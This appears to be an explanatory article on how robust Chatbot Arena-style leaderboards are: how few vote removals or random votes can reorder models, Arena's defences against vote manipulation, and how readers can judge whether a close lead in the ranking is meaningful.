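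Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the search on rankings that treat models with overlapping intervals as tied. On Chatbot Arena, removing 29 votes brought another model into the group in first place. On Search Arena, this took 25 votes, fewer than the 61 needed to change the leader outright, probably because a model can join a tie without overtaking anyone. On WebDev Arena, removing 160 votes left the sole leader tied for first.

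Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter condition, which required the lower model to overtake the higher one by more than both models' error ranges. Meeting it took, on average, 13 times as many changes as swapping two places. For 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, the number of votes that had to be removed rose from two to 19.

Unlike most confidence intervals, the targeted search doesn't assume that votes are independent. It gives a sense of how much the ranking could change if even a few votes were mistaken in the same direction, though no random accident would remove exactly the votes that affect the ranking most.

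### Careless votes

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) had already studied how Arena voters who click at random could affect the rankings. Using the same Chatbot Arena release, they randomized the results of 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes and tracked the ranks of three models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
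| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7B (v0.2) | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places. Llama-2-13B first fell two places and then rose above its original rank, which suggests that luck caused much of the movement. The table gives only one result for each setting, so it doesn't show how much the ranks would vary across repeated random draws.

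Random votes also shrink the gaps between scores. If a model should win 64% of its battles and 10% of the votes are random, it will win 62.6%, and its lead will fall from 100 points to about 90. Models that are close are more likely to change places by chance.

Zhao and colleagues could not estimate how many Arena votes are careless, but the founding team's comparison of voters with experts allows a rough guess. Voters gave GPT-4-Turbo 81% of its battles with Llama-2-13B, while experts gave it 88%. If random clicking were the only cause of this gap, about 18% of the votes would be random. The true share may be well below that, because the sample was small and a voter who overlooks a factual error is not clicking at random.

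Careless voting did not seem to grow in 2024. If it had, the stronger model's share of decisive votes would have fallen, but Chen and colleagues found that it stayed flat. Their result can't show how many votes were careless to begin with.

Careless votes are also hard to filter out, because honest people often disagree, and a filter that removed every unusual vote would remove many sincere ones. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear criteria, unlimited time and an interest in the subject, but their agreement still ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

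Zhao and colleagues think it may be easier to detect careless users than careless votes, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall. Detecting careless users requires many votes per person, which Arena often doesn't have. Zhao and colleagues also suggest asking voters to give reasons for their choices. Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, so that the regression can give hesitant votes less weight. Both questions would slow voting, so a platform that relies on volunteers might collect fewer votes.

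### Deliberate manipulation and Arena's protections

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that people can often recognise anonymous models from their answers, which makes vote manipulation possible. The researchers worked with Arena's developers on defences and concluded that these made manipulation substantially more expensive.

In its May 2025 policy, LMArena listed its main protections:

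- It looks for malicious users and filters out low-quality data.
- It uses Cloudflare's bot protection on all traffic and Google's reCAPTCHA on every chat and vote.
- It limits how many votes can come from one network address in a day.
- It delays updates to the ranking so that staff can deal with problems by hand.

LMArena also said it was planning further statistical checks and optional user accounts. Arena's policy of April 2026 no longer lists safeguards. It says that the ranking code is open and that Arena releases part of its data, so outsiders can audit some of the results. They can't use the code and the released data to check how many suspicious votes Arena catches or misses.

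### Reading a close ranking

Readers of an arena table should first treat models within each other's margin of error as tied. Arena's rank column gives each model a different number, but Arena considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap.

A reader can also estimate how many votes support a lead. Removing one result between equally strong models changes a score by roughly 350 points divided by the model's number of votes. The number of removals needed to reverse two models is therefore about

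lead in points × votes for the model with fewer votes / 350

The formula gives about ten removed votes for the 505-to-495 example, and the exact answer is 11. For a large arena the formula is only approximate, and searching for votes with surprising results could change the top rank with fewer removals.

In the September 2026 table, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.6 (High) by two points and had the fewer votes of the two, 27,189. Removing about 155 votes would reverse their order. Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) was three points behind the leader but had only 2,906 votes, so removing about 25 votes would put it ahead.

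The two-point lead is unreliable even though it takes 155 vote removals to reverse it, because the models' error ranges overlap almost completely. A lead should pass both the vote-removal check and the error-range check before a reader relies on it. If it fails either check, it is better to choose between the models by price, speed or a test on the reader's own prompts.
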